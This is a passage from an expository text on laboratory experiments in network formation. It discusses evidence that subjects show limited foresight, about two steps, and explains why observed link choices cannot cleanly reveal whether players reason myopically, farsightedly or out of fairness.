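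### From full foresight to limited foresight

The same team extended the experiment in a chapter of Mantovani (2012), *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*. The new version again used groups of four and links that needed mutual consent, but it had three sets of payoffs. Myopic players would stay in the empty network under all three, while farsighted players would form a different network under each.

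| Farsighted prediction | Payoffs | Could a coalition improve on it? | Short farsighted path away? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete network | equal | no | no | most groups ended there |
| triangle with one player left out | unequal | yes | no | most groups ended there |
| line of four | unequal | no | yes, two steps | one in five groups ended there |

With the third set of payoffs, half of the groups finished without any links. They had reached the line almost as often as other groups had reached their farsighted networks, but most later left it.

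Unequal payoffs cannot explain this on their own, because groups did settle on the equally unfair triangle. The possibility of several players changing their links together cannot explain it either, because a coalition could improve on the triangle but not on the line. Mantovani attributes the result to limited foresight. Subjects could see that two changes would take them from the line to a network they preferred, but they did not see the later changes that would undo the gain and would have deterred a fully farsighted player.

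This could not have shown up under the 2011 payoffs. Everyone earned more in the complete network than in the empty one, and no farsighted improving path led away from the complete network, so anyone who had reached it had reason to stay. The design could distinguish people who looked only at the next payoff from everyone else, but it could not distinguish limited from unlimited foresight.

The new analysis also classified decisions by level of foresight instead of by two rules, with level one being myopia. A change to the network is consistent with level $k$ if it lies on a farsighted improving path of at most $k$ steps. A decision to leave the network as it is fits level $k$ only if no such path includes the change that the player refused. By this measure, subjects looked about two steps ahead.

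In the final version, *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016) reject both full myopia and full farsightedness. They conclude that myopically and farsightedly stable networks fail to emerge if players with limited foresight would leave them. Which stable network a group reached depended on the amount of foresight needed to sustain it, not on efficiency or cooperation.

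According to the later summary by two of the team's members, most subjects in this version are best described as myopic and many others as having limited foresight. The contrast with the 8 per cent in 2011 is less surprising than it looks, because the earlier test set aside all decisions on which its two rules agreed, including many of those that raised a subject's immediate payoff. It therefore depended heavily on a few early links that myopic players should refuse. Someone who accepted these links and then followed their immediate interest could count as farsighted. In the later analysis, a change that immediately raises a subject's payoff is consistent with every level of foresight, including myopia.

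The graded measure has difficulties too, because it can understate a player's foresight. A farsighted player might refuse a link because they prefer a different path or want somebody else to move first. The measure would count this refusal as evidence against a high level of foresight just because one suitable path included the link.

Limited foresight also does not explain all of the 2011 data. With those payoffs, farsighted improving paths from the empty network lead only to networks with at least five links. A person who looked two steps ahead would see no reason to form the first link, yet almost every group formed one. Subjects may have noticed that the complete network paid everyone 40 and tried to build it without planning a particular number of steps ahead, especially since trying cost nothing.

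Evidence from other games also points to limited foresight. Mantovani's thesis reports three experiments, only one of which involved networks, in which most subjects looked two to four steps ahead. In one of the two experiments without networks, two players took turns adding numbers to a running total, and whoever reached a target number won a prize. When there was also a smaller prize for reaching an earlier number, most players first worked out how to win the smaller prize.

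Morbitzer and colleagues based the short horizons in their simulations on similar evidence. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero. Many people pick numbers near 33, as if they expected others to choose at random. The most common choices are near 22, which would be best if others picked 33.

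These numbers describe steps of reasoning about what other players are thinking, in a game where everyone chooses at the same time. Foresight in network formation requires predicting a sequence of changes by different people, usually without knowing who will get the chance to move. The numbers are often taken to show that people think one or two steps ahead, but there is no reason to expect the same person to manage the same number of steps in both tasks.

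### What a choice reveals about reasoning

Most of these experiments infer how people think from the links they form, but different kinds of reasoning can lead to the same choice. In the 2011 experiment, three subjects who have formed a triangle earn 12 points each, while the fourth earns 32. If one of the three offers the fourth a link, accepting it would reduce the fourth subject's payoff to 22 and raise the proposer's to 120.

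A myopic subject would refuse because of the loss of 10. Someone who looked further ahead could see that the remaining links would soon form and bring everyone to 40, but might still refuse because they disliked falling 98 points behind their new partner, even temporarily. The refusal alone does not show which reason the subject had.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues considered fairness using Fehr and Schmidt's standard model, in which players lose some satisfaction when others earn more than they do, and usually lose less when others earn less. They proved that adding fairness doesn't change the predictions that myopic players remain in the empty network and farsighted players build the complete one.

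The reason is easy to see for the first link. Both players who form it drop from 20 points to 2, while the other two earn 26. If being behind matters as much as the average gap itself, each linked player's satisfaction falls to

$$2 - \frac{24 + 24}{3} = -14.$$

A dislike of inequality therefore makes a myopic player even less willing to start, so it cannot by itself explain why so many groups did. It could still affect later choices, as in the triangle.

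Concern for the group as a whole is harder to rule out. Kirchsteiger and colleagues point out that the complete network does not have the highest total payoff. It yields 160 points, while a triangle with one additional player attached yields 172. But in the triangle network, one player earns 120 and nobody else earns more than 22. People who wanted the group to do well and share the gains equally would still aim for the complete network, and their choices would look farsighted.

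Confused subjects can also be misclassified as farsighted. Under the 2011 rule, a subject who agreed to every link without looking at the payoffs would appear perfectly farsighted for the first 19 stages. To reduce this risk, the researchers required subjects to answer control questions correctly and then practise in one training stage and three trial stages. The share classified as farsighted rose from 58 per cent in the first game to 79 per cent in the third, which suggests that most were learning something about the game rather than clicking at random.

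Confusion is unlikely to explain every departure from best response in Callander and Plott's experiments. All the subjects had completed a practice exercise. Those in the second series also had time to correct mistakes, and none of them mentioned confusion or boredom when asked about their strategy afterwards. However, people do not always recognise or admit that they were confused.

A choice that looks myopic may come from an accurate forecast. If one member of a group of four refuses every link, the other three cannot reach the complete network. They can form a triangle and earn 12 each, or return to the empty network and earn 20. A farsighted subject who recognises this will cut their links and refuse new ones, as a myopic subject would. The 2011 rule allows for such a change of plan, but only at stage 20, so someone who gave up at stage 10 would seem myopic for the next ten stages. Kirchsteiger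 and colleagues tried different versions of the rule and obtained similar results, so this misclassification probably did not affect many subjects.

The same ambiguity limits what we can conclude from Carrillo and Gaduh's finding that most decisions were myopically rational. If a link immediately raises a player's payoff and nobody will react to it, myopic and farsighted players will both accept it. The share of decisions that look myopic therefore depends on how often immediate and eventual gains conflict in the experiment. Unless two experiments create such conflicts equally often, a higher share in one does not mean that its subjects looked less far ahead.
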